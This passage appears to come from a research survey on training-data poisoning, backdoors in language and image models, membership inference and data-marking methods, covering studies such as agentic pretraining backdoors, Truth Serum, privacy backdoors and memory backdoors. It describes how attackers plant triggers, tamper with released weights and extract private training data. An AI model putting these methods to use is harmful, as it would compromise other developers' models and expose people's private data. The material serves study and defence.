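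Attack success also depends on which poisoned examples the attacker uses. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, clean data, trigger, target behavior and number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which examples were chosen from a larger pool. In tests on Llama-3-8B, attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. A threshold measured with randomly chosen examples may therefore be too high for an attacker who chooses them carefully.

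### Survival under further training

The number of examples needed to plant a backdoor is a poor predictor of how long it lasts. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their backdoored Pythia models on clean text alone, attack success declined slowly. In one test, they gave the model five fully poisoned batches near the end of its pretraining and then completed the original schedule. The decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean training as the one before. Some of the backdoor remained at the end. As it weakened, the model also became better at ignoring phrases that resembled the trigger.

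How quickly the attack's success rate fell during clean training depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged in the batches. Under three arrangements, the attack succeeded almost every time before clean training began, but the success rates then fell at different speeds, and one that fell faster than another at first later ended up higher. The researchers draw no general rule from three cases, but a high success rate immediately after poisoning is a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

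Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor more thoroughly. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterward reduced attack success almost to zero. Examples that directly contradict the backdoor work much faster. For instance, 50 to 100 German questions with English answers considerably weakened a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German. A developer who does not know what the backdoor does could not easily choose such examples. Safety training removes some backdoors but not others, and evidence on whether larger models keep them more often is still limited.

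Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor from pretraining survives all the later stages that turn a model into a software agent. They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data. The backdoor was to make the agent issue a particular command. The table shows its success after the last stage, averaged over three training runs:

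| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger: success per attempt | Ordinary text: at least one success in 32 attempts | Rare characters as trigger: at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Success rose with model size for both triggers, but individual runs varied widely. For the middle model with the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt figure ranged from 24% to 84%. Using the same data at every size brings the experiment close to one that could separate capacity from learning efficiency, but it measures only the final result, and the smallest model had about 167 training tokens per parameter while the largest had 25. The small models may have learned the rule less efficiently or had less capacity left for it. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models may also be better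 at keeping a rare association through later training.

A share of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents in this experiment, far more than 250. The researchers also tried smaller numbers, with each model's dataset proportional to its size. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate after the later stages was 0% at all three sizes. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model and 20.8% for the middle one. In a separate test with the same number of documents, the figure for the largest model was only 0.8%. These were all single runs, so they do not establish a trend, but they give no sign that the number of documents needed for a backdoor to survive later training is constant across model sizes.

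The 0% result is consistent with the 250-document experiment, which used a simpler behavior and tested the models before any later training. It does not show that the later stages removed a working backdoor, because the 250 documents may never have created this more complex one. Before those stages, the models had not learned the conversation format used in the tests, and even models trained on far more poison rarely produced the command.

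## Tests on released models with unknown training data

Outsiders rarely know what was in a released model's training data, so they usually cannot be sure whether an attack's predictions are correct. Most tests on released models have therefore either inferred membership from publication dates or used the few models whose training data is public. Outsiders also cannot afford to train dozens of reference models of the same size, as LiRA requires.

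### Benchmarks that split texts by date

A text written after a developer collected a model's training data cannot be in that data. WikiMIA, a 2023 benchmark, relies on this. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages about events from 2023 or later, so it can test any model trained in between. But the two groups also differ in topic and wording, and an attack may detect those differences instead of membership.

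Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured this problem with "blind" classifiers, which read the texts but never consult a model. The simplest one looked for dates in each text and answered "member" if the latest was before 2023. On WikiMIA, it identified 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack identified 43.2%. A classifier that used the words in each text identified 94.7%. Blind classifiers also beat the best published attack on seven other benchmarks:

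| Benchmark | Measure | Best attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
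| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Researchers had tried to make members and non-members alike in some of these benchmarks. The Gutenberg benchmark matched the books' original publication dates, but its non-members entered the online library later, after a link in the preface had changed from ".htm" to ".html". Even without such formatting clues, a blind classifier identified 16.6% of members. The narrowest arXiv benchmark compared papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase tied to a conference deadline that month.

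Despite these results, the attacks may still detect some membership, since a score can reflect both membership and date. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because most of the blind classifiers were trained on labeled examples from both groups, which many attacks do not require. When no author appeared in both the classifier's training and test data, the blind AUC on BookMIA fell to 0.803, below that of the best attack. Still, if a classifier can separate the groups without using the model, a high attack score on that benchmark is not evidence of leakage.

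### Near-chance results on a random split

The Pile, a public text collection, has a test set that its creators kept out of the training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) used this test set to try five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the rest of the collection. One attack used only the loss. The others tried to adjust for each text's difficulty, for example by subtracting another model's loss or by dividing the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib.

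On models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, no attack reached an AUC above 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub, where the highest was 0.717. Larger models leaked slightly more. Across the whole Pile, the AUC of the attack with a reference model rose from 0.511 at 160 million parameters to 0.558 at 12 billion. The training data was the same at every size, so this rise supports the view that greater capacity makes membership inference easier, but it is small for a 75-fold increase in parameters.

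Duan and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the training schedule, since these models are trained for about one pass over a huge dataset. In a separate family of models trained for multiple passes, attack success rose roughly in line with the number of passes. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered attack success. The effect of repeated passes is consistent with the controlled experiments of Hayes and colleagues, although their attacks with many reference models did detect some members after a single pass.

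Another difficulty is that non-members can share much of their text with members. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a non-member Wikipedia text also appeared in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in non-member GitHub code. Duan and colleagues also found that changing a few tokens of a member made the attacks classify it as a non-member, often more confidently than they did real non-members. Yet the altered text would still contain almost everything its owner might want to keep private.

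### Benchmarks rebuilt in 2026

Even the official split of the Pile is not entirely fair. To keep the non-members new to the model, Duan and colleagues removed those that overlapped heavily with the training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that this filter changes only the non-members. It removes a rare non-member that has a near-copy in the training set, but an equally rare member can remain. They cite a test in which a blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some sets filtered this way. The filtering may partly explain the high scores on GitHub code, where overlap is greatest.

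CheckMIABench avoids the problem by using the order of the training data. Developers shuffle the data before training, and some publish both the order and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. Texts used in training before a checkpoint are members for that checkpoint, and later texts are non-members. Since the shuffle was random, the groups differ only by chance. For Pythia, CheckMIABench uses a checkpoint more than 95% of the way through the first pass through the data. Four kinds of blind classifier had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split, so they could not tell the groups apart.

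Wang and colleagues ran six membership inference attacks on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Every AUC was between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5, the score for random guessing. With standard errors of about 0.013, the researchers could have missed a true AUC of 0.52, but the results rule out the high scores seen on date-split benchmarks. Stronger attacks such as LiRA could still succeed, but the researchers lacked the resources to train the reference models it needs.

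Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-DETECT*, cover more of the training process. They use OLMo 2, a family of models with published data for all three stages of training: pretraining on general text, mid-training on a smaller amount of selected material, and post-training on instructions and conversations. They built matched groups in four steps:

1. Take candidate non-members from the same sources as the training data. If the developers had applied a quality threshold, take texts just below it.
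2. Discard any candidate if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appear in the training data.
3. Search the training data for members that match the remaining non-members in number, length, word frequencies and, where known, date. If there was a quality threshold, use texts just above it.
4. Check the result with a blind classifier. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every type of data.

The researchers tested 18 attacks. The best, with an average AUC of 0.68, were the simple zlib attack and a much more elaborate one that trains on labeled examples. The zlib attack's AUC was 0.59 for pretraining data, 0.78 for mid-training data and 0.67 for post-training data. These differences came mostly from the type of data, as the average results of the more effective attacks show:

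| Data | Stage | Average copies of each member in training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Pretraining | 9.0 | 0.62 |
| Academic papers | Pretraining | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| Web text about mathematics | Pretraining | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | Mid-training | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics forum posts | Mid-training | 6.0 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K with worked solutions | Post-training | 1.3 | 0.90 |
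| Harder math problems with worked solutions | Post-training | 1.5 | 0.74 |
| Chat conversations | Post-training | 2.0 | 0.62 |

Without the three sets of purpose-built math problems, the averages for the three stages were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55. Mathematical subject matter alone does not explain why these problems are so exposed, because ordinary web text and forum posts about mathematics are not as exposed. The number of copies does not explain it either, because web pages had the most copies. This weakens the idea that repetition accounts for most leakage, although a count of copies may miss reworded versions of the same problem.

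Model size mattered more for the exposed data than the overall average suggests. Across all types of data, the average AUC of the attacks that need no labeled examples rose only from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion. On the school math problems, however, the zlib attack's AUC was 0.89 against the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.99 against the largest.

OLMo-Detect removes overlapping texts only from the non-members, a practice that Wang and colleagues criticize. The later matching and the blind check make a difference in vocabulary unlikely, but the remaining non-members could still be harder to predict for reasons that a word-based classifier cannot detect. The modest scores on pretraining data may therefore include some bias. Shi and colleagues showed that mismatched groups can easily raise or lower an attack's score. When they chose members at random,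 the AUC of the loss attack on web text about mathematics rose by 0.29, while that of the zlib attack fell by 0.31.

Access to a model's internal activations has not solved the problem either. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Pythia models and of models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After correcting for differences between the texts, Braun found no contamination in any of the models. Because the method missed known contamination, its negative results for the other models are weak evidence that they are clean.

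### Can an attack prove that a work was used?

Authors and publishers want to show that developers trained on their work without permission, and several researchers have proposed membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that it cannot serve this purpose for an ordinary published work. To accuse a developer fairly, the owner of a work *x* must show that the attack would rarely flag a model that had not trained on it:

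false positive rate = Pr[attack flags *x* | model trained on the same data without *x*]

The false positive rate for a text *x* is the probability, over repeated training runs without *x*, that the attack flags *x*. Measuring it would require training the model again many times without *x*, which an outsider cannot do. Testing the existing model on other texts measures only how often the attack flags those texts. Suppose training without *x* gives a model with a loss of 0 on *x* half the time and 1 the other half, while the loss on every other unseen text is always 1. An attack that flags losses below 0.5 never flags the other texts, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, but its true rate for *x* is 50%.

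Zhang and colleagues object to comparing a model's loss on published work with its loss on unpublished drafts, which the developer cannot have used. A final version differs from its drafts in quality and structure, and publication also changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if the developer had removed every copy of the books from the training data, the model would still assign the real name a higher probability, because it would have been trained on reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan pages about Harry Potter. A lower loss on the published text would then reflect the books' fame and would not show that the model was trained on them.

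The argument does not say that models leak nothing, and it allows for valid tests when the owner prepares in advance. Suppose that a publisher picks one string at random from 1,000 meaningless candidates and hides it in a web page, where readers will not see it but a program collecting text will. Later, the publisher ranks all 1,000 strings by the model's loss. If the model did not train on the page, the hidden string is equally likely to be any of the candidates, so its chance of landing in the top 10 is at most 1%. In general, for *N* candidates,

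false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

when the publisher makes an accusation only if the string ranks in the top *k*. This holds for any model and any training procedure, because the randomness comes from the publisher's choice. Such a string is called a canary. It must carry no useful information, or other pages might repeat it. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns in the wording, and some marks of this general kind can work as backdoors.

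Canaries and watermarks cannot help with works that are already public. The remaining option for those works is extraction, where the owner gets the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance. But experiments by Hayes and colleagues showed that a model can leak membership without being able to reproduce the text, so many works used in training would fail this test. Canary tests can also miss works used in training, even with a low false positive rate, because a canary may not leave a detectable trace, especially if the model trains on it only once.

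In court, the developer also has an interest in hiding the evidence. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers a developer who paraphrases the training texts, and concludes that the attacks respond mainly to wording and to differences between groups of texts. The sensitivity to small changes that Duan and colleagues found is consistent with this conclusion.

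### Testing whole collections

A publisher may care about thousands of articles, and weak evidence from each can be combined. Suppose an attack's AUC on single paragraphs is 0.53, its scores are normally distributed, and the paragraphs are independent. The AUC for the average score of *K* paragraphs is then Φ(0.075 × √*K*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.77 for 100 paragraphs and 0.93 for 400.

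Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, tested this idea on the Pile. They computed ten membership scores for each paragraph, combined them with weights learned from 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, and compared the results for a whole document or collection with those for known non-members. Against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the AUCs were:

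| Unit tested | arXiv papers | Hacker News discussions | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

The attack worked well only on large collections. With a few dozen arXiv papers, it was barely better than guessing. The Hacker News result for 500 documents is very uncertain, with a reported margin of ±0.34. The arXiv part of the Pile has only about 4,800 non-member papers, so the collections overlapped and the tests were far from independent.

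Combining texts also amplifies any other difference between the groups. If the suspect articles are slightly easier to predict than the comparison articles for reasons unrelated to training, a test on 500 of them may report near-certain membership. Dataset inference is a family of tests that report a p-value for a whole collection. According to *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), this p-value is meaningful only if the comparison set is unseen and comes from the same distribution as the suspect set.

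Owners seldom have such a set. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, run the test with more access to the model than the public has. The third party could then see the model's probabilities but would still need comparison texts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that an owner could deliberately supply mismatched texts to make a false accusation succeed. It suggests training a small text generator on some of the owner's work, using it to write the comparison texts, and then correcting for differences between real and generated text. The correction has to be very good, and this method does not answer the Harry Potter objection, because nobody has quoted or reviewed the generated text.

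Some companies' models return only text, without probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests such models by fine-tuning them on part of a collection and measuring how much their completions change on the rest. The researchers expect a larger change if the model has seen the collection before, and they compare it with the change for texts known to be new. Across the 22 parts of the Pile, the AUC was 0.979 on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. On GPT-3.5, the method gave a p-value of 0.00006 for member books and 0.71 for non-members. The GPT-3.5 result is much weaker evidence than the Pile result because it used BookMIA, whose non-members are newer books.

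### Public image classifiers

For image classifiers, the training data is often a standard public dataset, so membership is easier to check. In *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 910 public models trained on 42 datasets and tested whether laboratory findings also held for them. Most of the models came from developers who wanted the highest possible accuracy, whereas security researchers often train their own target models with little tuning. CIFAR-100 models in well-known attack papers averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the public ones.

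The success of membership inference on the well-trained public models depended heavily on the dataset. It was weak for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The better of the main attacks had an average AUC of about 0.565, and a trained attack classifier was usually no better than guessing. Earlier papers had reported much higher success on the same datasets. The researchers attribute the difference to the public models' higher accuracy and smaller gap between training and test accuracy. On CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species with few pictures of each, the AUC was above 0.8 for almost every model.

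As in laboratory tests, released models with a larger accuracy gap tended to leak more, although the correlation was only 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet. Earlier work had found that an attack classifier does equally well with all of a model's confidences or only the top three, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using only the top three raised the AUC by about 5% on average. Poorly trained models leaked less than well-trained ones with the same accuracy gap, so testing poorly trained models can underestimate the risk.

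The study reports only AUCs and did not use LiRA, so its low averages do not rule out that an attacker could identify some of the people or pictures in the training data. Carlini and colleagues had already used LiRA to identify some of the training images of a public CIFAR-10 network.

The researchers also ran three backdoor detectors on public models that they assumed to be clean. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to a given class. It repeats this for each class and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change. It flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of the SVHN models, far more than in its original tests. The supposed triggers included shapes such as the outline of a bird for the class "bird" and the digit 8 for the class "8". These false alarms fit the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues that an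 ordinary feature can behave like a trigger.

The other two detectors, STRIP and NEO, raised no false alarms. However, they look for triggers in a model's input images, and the researchers gave them only clean images. A model with a hidden backdoor would probably have passed too, so the result is weak evidence of how many public models contain one.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

An outsider can plausibly get text into a training set, because developers collect much of their training data from public websites where anyone can publish. The canary test also depends on this. Even if a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor, as in the 250-document experiment, they would still have to get through the developer's filters, which that experiment did not test.

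In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers estimated that an attacker could have controlled about 0.01% of either of two large public image datasets for around $60. The datasets are lists of web addresses, and the image at an address can change after someone compiles the list. The researchers demonstrated the weakness but did not poison anyone's model.

Tampering with a finished model requires no access to its training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) that people can alter downloaded models with little outside oversight. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open language model, to give a false answer about who first walked on the Moon, and uploaded it to the public repository Hugging Face under a misleading name. The company did this as a warning and disclosed it.

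There are few publicly confirmed attacks by anyone other than researchers. The spam campaign against Gmail that NIST describes was a real case of poisoning, but not a confirmed backdoor. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a successful backdoor is hard to notice.

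## Experiments that combine the two attacks

If membership inference and backdoors draw on the same capacity, an attacker who tampers with training should be able to change how much the model leaks. Leakage could fall if a backdoor uses up capacity that would otherwise hold memorized examples, or rise if the tampering makes the network memorize more. Wang and Luan note that one attack can strengthen or weaken another. For example, poisoning can increase membership leakage, while a backdoor can make it harder to copy a model by querying it.

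### Poisoning that exposes a chosen example

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) changes the membership inference game by letting the attacker add some examples to the victim's training set before training. The attacker knows the target example, such as a photograph, but not whether the training set contains it.

Adding correctly labeled copies of the photograph would make the network memorize it, but this would not help the attacker, because the network would then be confident about the photograph whether or not the victim had used it. The attacker needs the victim's own copy to change the network's confidence as much as possible.

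The attacker can do this perfectly against a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an input the most common label among the *k* most similar training examples. For *k* = 5, the attacker adds four exact copies of the target, two with the right label and two with the same wrong label, plus a slightly altered copy with that wrong label. If the victim's copy is also in the training set, the five nearest examples are the exact copies, and three of them have the right label. Otherwise, the five nearest are the attacker's, and three of them have the wrong label, so a single query reveals membership.

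For neural networks, the researchers added several copies of the target, all with the same wrong label, which made the victim's correctly labeled copy an outlier. Without poisoning, one network's confidence that a picture showed a ship was at least 99.98% whether or not the picture was a member. With 16 mislabeled copies, it was between 0.4% and 28.5% for a member and at most 2.4% for a non-member. The difference comes from the loss function. With 16 wrong labels and one right label for the same picture, the total loss is lowest when the confidence in the right label is 1/17, or about 6%. Without the victim's copy, the loss is lowest when that confidence is zero.

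Tramèr and colleagues attacked 250 random CIFAR-10 images with LiRA. Adding eight mislabeled copies of each image to the training set raised the share of members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate from 7% to 59%. Among the 5% of images hardest to attack, four copies raised this share from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning made little difference for the most exposed 5%, where the attack caught 73% of members without it.

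The networks were the same size with and without poisoning, so greater capacity cannot explain the increase in leakage. They evidently had enough capacity to treat even the safest images as special cases, but did not do so under ordinary training. As in the privacy onion experiments, an image's exposure depended on the other training data. Leakage from untargeted images did not change, although the many mislabeled copies lowered test accuracy from 92% to 88%.

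Two variations support this explanation. In the first, the copies of an image had different wrong labels, and the attack caught fewer members at low false positive rates than it did without poisoning. The network spread its confidence over many classes, and one correctly labeled copy hardly changed that. In the second, the researchers capped the loss of each training example. Adding more than one mislabeled copy then made the attack less successful at low false positive rates, because the victim's copy could no longer affect training enough to counteract the mislabeled ones.

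An attacker who supplies half of the training data can make membership inference more effective against everyone else's examples at once. This could happen if two hospitals pooled their records to train a model. In a CIFAR-10 test, the attacker gave all 12,500 of its images the same label. Membership inference then identified 16% of the other party's training images at a 0.1% false positive rate, up from 9% without the attack.

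Poisoning also made secrets easier to extract from small versions of GPT-2. The researchers placed a random six-digit number after a passage in the training text, then ranked all million possible numbers by how probable each was under the model compared with reference models. Without poisoning, finding the number took a median of 9,018 guesses. When the attacker chose an unusual passage to precede the number and added 64 copies of that passage followed by zeros, the median fell to 230.

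### Tampering with a model before fine-tuning

Truth Serum requires access to the victim's training data, which a careful developer may check for wrong labels. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) instead tamper with a pretrained model. A victim downloads it, fine-tunes it on clean private data and lets others query the result. The attacker must choose the target examples before releasing the model, without knowing which of them the victim will use.

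For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the attacker trains the model to have a high loss on the targets while keeping its loss on ordinary data low:

α × (average loss on ordinary data) − (1 − α) × (average loss on targets)

Fine-tuning then lowers the loss on the targets in the victim's data much more than on the others. This worked less well for language models, so the researchers changed the minus sign to a plus, which makes the model memorize all the targets in advance. During fine-tuning, the model's memory of the targets in the victim's data is reinforced, and the model gradually forgets the others. Both methods widen the difference in loss between members and non-members, although the first starts by raising the loss on the targets and the second starts by lowering it.

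| Model and fine-tuning data | Weights the victim trains | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate: original model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | All | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | All | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | Final layer only | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| GPT-Neo, text with personal records | All | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| GPT-Neo, text with personal records | Added LoRA weights only | 2.0% | 32.6% |
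| ClinicalBERT, notes with invented patients | All | 2.4% | 93.3% |

The attack was hard to notice from the model's performance. On ImageNet, accuracy after fine-tuning was 74.8% with the tampered model and 75.0% with the original. The language model experiments favored the attacker, because each planted record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data.

Training fewer weights reduced leakage, as the capacity account predicts. But even when the victim trained only the final layer or a small set of added weights, a tampered model leaked more than an untampered model whose weights were all trained. The starting weights therefore mattered more than the number of trainable ones. With one exception, larger models also leaked more, but the models compared came from several families and differed in more than size.

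The tampering also exposed personal records that the attacker had not targeted. The membership inference attack identified about 66% of these at the same false positive rate, so the tampering's effect cannot come only from storing the targeted records in advance. The model may have become more sensitive to records of that kind.

Wen and colleagues call their method a backdoor, but it does not need a trigger. A malicious provider can also recover the fine-tuning data itself. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, altered a model's weights so that an attacker could reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, used a trigger and recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 user queries in a fine-tuning dataset word for word.

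### Why an ordinary backdoor does not help

Mislabeled copies can noticeably lower a model's accuracy, whereas a conventional backdoor leaves it almost unchanged. Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?*, therefore tested whether a backdoor could increase leakage without being so easy to notice. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and added between one and 16 poisoned copies of each of 250 images. They then attacked the networks with LiRA, using 19 reference models:

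| Poisoned copies | Clean test accuracy | AUC of the membership attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 0.60 |
| Target images with wrong labels (Truth Serum) | 84.7–85.9% | 0.92–0.98 |
| Images with a BadNets trigger | About 90.8% | 0.55–0.57 |
| Images with a TaCT trigger | About 90.9% | 0.50–0.52 |

TaCT is a backdoor designed to make a network's internal responses to triggered and clean images similar. The BadNets backdoor worked on about 94% of triggered images, so the network had learned the trigger even though leakage did not increase. Goto and colleagues also tested two less visible backdoors, but the results are hard to interpret because these backdoors did not work reliably and lowered clean accuracy to between 43% and 77%.

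The difference comes from how each kind of poisoning affects the loss on the target. In Truth Serum, the target and its poisoned copies are the same picture with contradictory labels, so the poison raises the target's loss and the victim's correctly labeled copy has a large effect on it. With a backdoor, the network can fit both labels by learning that the trigger overrides the rest of the image. The clean target has no trigger, so its loss stays low whether or not it is a member. The target was also an outlier in the network's internal activations after direct poisoning, but looked like an ordinary image after backdoor poisoning.

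The BadNets networks leaked slightly less than the clean ones. The backdoor might have used some of the capacity that the networks would otherwise have used to memorize training data. Or, because a triggered copy still contains most of the original picture, it may have taught the network some of what it would have learned from the target, so that the target's own presence made less difference. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

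Goto and colleagues tested standard triggers on one dataset and one network design, which is too narrow a test to support their conclusion that backdoors cannot assist membership inference. Tampering can also make a membership test worse. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) reports that poisoning can push tests on language models well below chance, so that non-members look more like members than real members do.

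### A trigger that retrieves training images

*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that deliberately stores training data in a network. The attacker tampers with the training code so that a classifier learns a second task alongside its normal one. When an input contains a pattern that indexes one small piece of a stored training image, the classifier's class scores encode the pixels of that piece. By submitting each index pattern in turn, the attacker can reassemble whole images using only queries.

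A vision transformer with 21.3 million parameters stored 5,000 CIFAR-100 images in this way. The reconstructions scored 0.915 on a measure of similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Storing the images lowered the model's classification accuracy from 71.4% to 62.2%.

This is far more information than the network needs to reproduce its training labels. A label from 100 classes takes about 6.6 bits, so all 50,000 labels take about 330,000 bits. Even if each reconstructed image contained only 1,000 bits, 5,000 of them would contain 5 million bits, or 15 times as much.

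The result is also plausible given the estimate by Morris and colleagues of 3.6 bits per parameter, although that estimate comes from language models. At that rate, this network could store about 77 million bits, or roughly 15,000 bits for each of 5,000 images. An uncompressed CIFAR image takes about 24,600 bits, and most images can be compressed considerably. With 15,000 images, the network could store only about 5,000 bits per image, and similarity in the experiments fell to around 0.7.

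Larger networks stored more images, but parameter count was not the only factor. A convolutional network with 27.6 million parameters stored only 100 images with a similarity of 0.827. Its design apparently made the second task much harder to learn than the transformer's did.

Luzon and colleagues argue that the two tasks compete for the same parameters. As evidence, they point out that classification improved when they made the catalog patterns too small for the network to read easily. Accuracy rose in three of four comparisons, but only by one to two percentage points, and it fell slightly in the fourth. Accuracy was also about the same with 2,000 stored images as with 5,000, so much of the initial drop in accuracy may have come from adding a conflicting task rather than from running out of capacity.

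The method also worked on a language model with 783 million parameters. After fine-tuning with the tampered code, the model reproduced working equivalents of about 96% of 10,000 stored programming examples. Its score on its normal task fell from 31% to 28%. These experiments measure how much a network can store when an attacker controls its training, and it may store much less during ordinary training.

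### Marking data to detect its use

A data owner can use a backdoor to find out whether someone trained a model on their data. In *Membership Inference via Backdooring* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2022), the owner adds a trigger to a few examples and changes their labels to a chosen target before releasing the data. The owner later queries a suspect model with new examples that contain the trigger. If the model gives the target label unusually often, the owner concludes that it was trained on the marked data.

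The null hypothesis is that the model gives the target label with a probability of at most β = 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. With *m* queries and an observed success rate α, the owner rejects this hypothesis if

√(*m* − 1) × (α − β) > *t* × √(α(1 − α))

where *t* is the critical value of the t-distribution for the chosen significance level. For ten classes, 30 queries and a 5% significance level, α must exceed about 23.3%. The researchers marked 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a faint white square. The success rate was 39.6% when the model trained on the marked images and 9.9% when it did not.

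The test can miss actual use of the data. For one of the other target labels tested, the success rate was only 26.6%, so a test with 30 queries would often fall below the threshold. The false positive guarantee also depends on a clean model giving the target label no more often than chance. *CBW* (2025), which applies the idea to voice recognition, stresses that a single matching answer is not proof, because clean models sometimes give the target label too. *X-Mark* (2026), which marks medical images, compares the model's output on each test image with and without the mark.

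Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, obtain an exact guarantee by choosing the targets at random. Their method detects whether a developer has trained a language model on the questions of a public test, which would inflate its score. The test's creators add questions with *B* different triggers and independently draw one of *K* answer options as the target for each. They count a trigger as active if the model's most common answer to questions containing it matches the target. A clean model has no information about the random draws, so whatever its habits, the number of active triggers follows a binomial distribution with *B* trials and probability 1/*K*. For eight triggers and ten options, the chance that a clean model matches at least seven is

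8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.00000073

The researchers fine-tuned five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for one pass on a test with a tenth of its questions replaced. Each fine-tuned model matched at least seven of the eight targets, while no clean model matched more than one. With only one trigger, two of the five clean models matched the target by chance and would have been falsely accused of training on the test. The guarantee has the same basis as that of the canary test for published text, because in both the randomness comes from the owner's choice.

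An owner can also mark data without including the response that the later test looks for. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) choose training texts that push a language model's weights in the same direction as training on a secret prompt and response would. When these texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, the model learned enough of the secret response for the test to give a p-value below 10^(−55). Because the secret never appears in the training data, a filter that stops the model from repeating training text word for word would not block the response.

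### Whether the attacks share a cause

In the memory backdoor, the attacker plants a hidden rule that stores training examples. Larger networks can store more of them, so capacity directly links the two attacks. The link is less direct for ordinary attacks. Truth Serum greatly increased leakage without adding capacity, and BadNets planted a working backdoor without increasing leakage. Capacity seems to make both attacks possible, but the training data and starting weights largely determine how much of that capacity each attack can use.

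No one has yet proved that an ordinary backdoor takes capacity away from memorized examples. To test this, researchers could train networks of several widths on the same data, with and without a backdoor, and measure both attacks on each network. If the backdoor and the memorized examples compete for limited capacity, adding a backdoor should reduce membership leakage most in the narrowest networks, and a backdoor that stores more information should reduce it further. If even the narrowest network has spare capacity, a simple trigger should barely change leakage at any width.

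## Tests of defences

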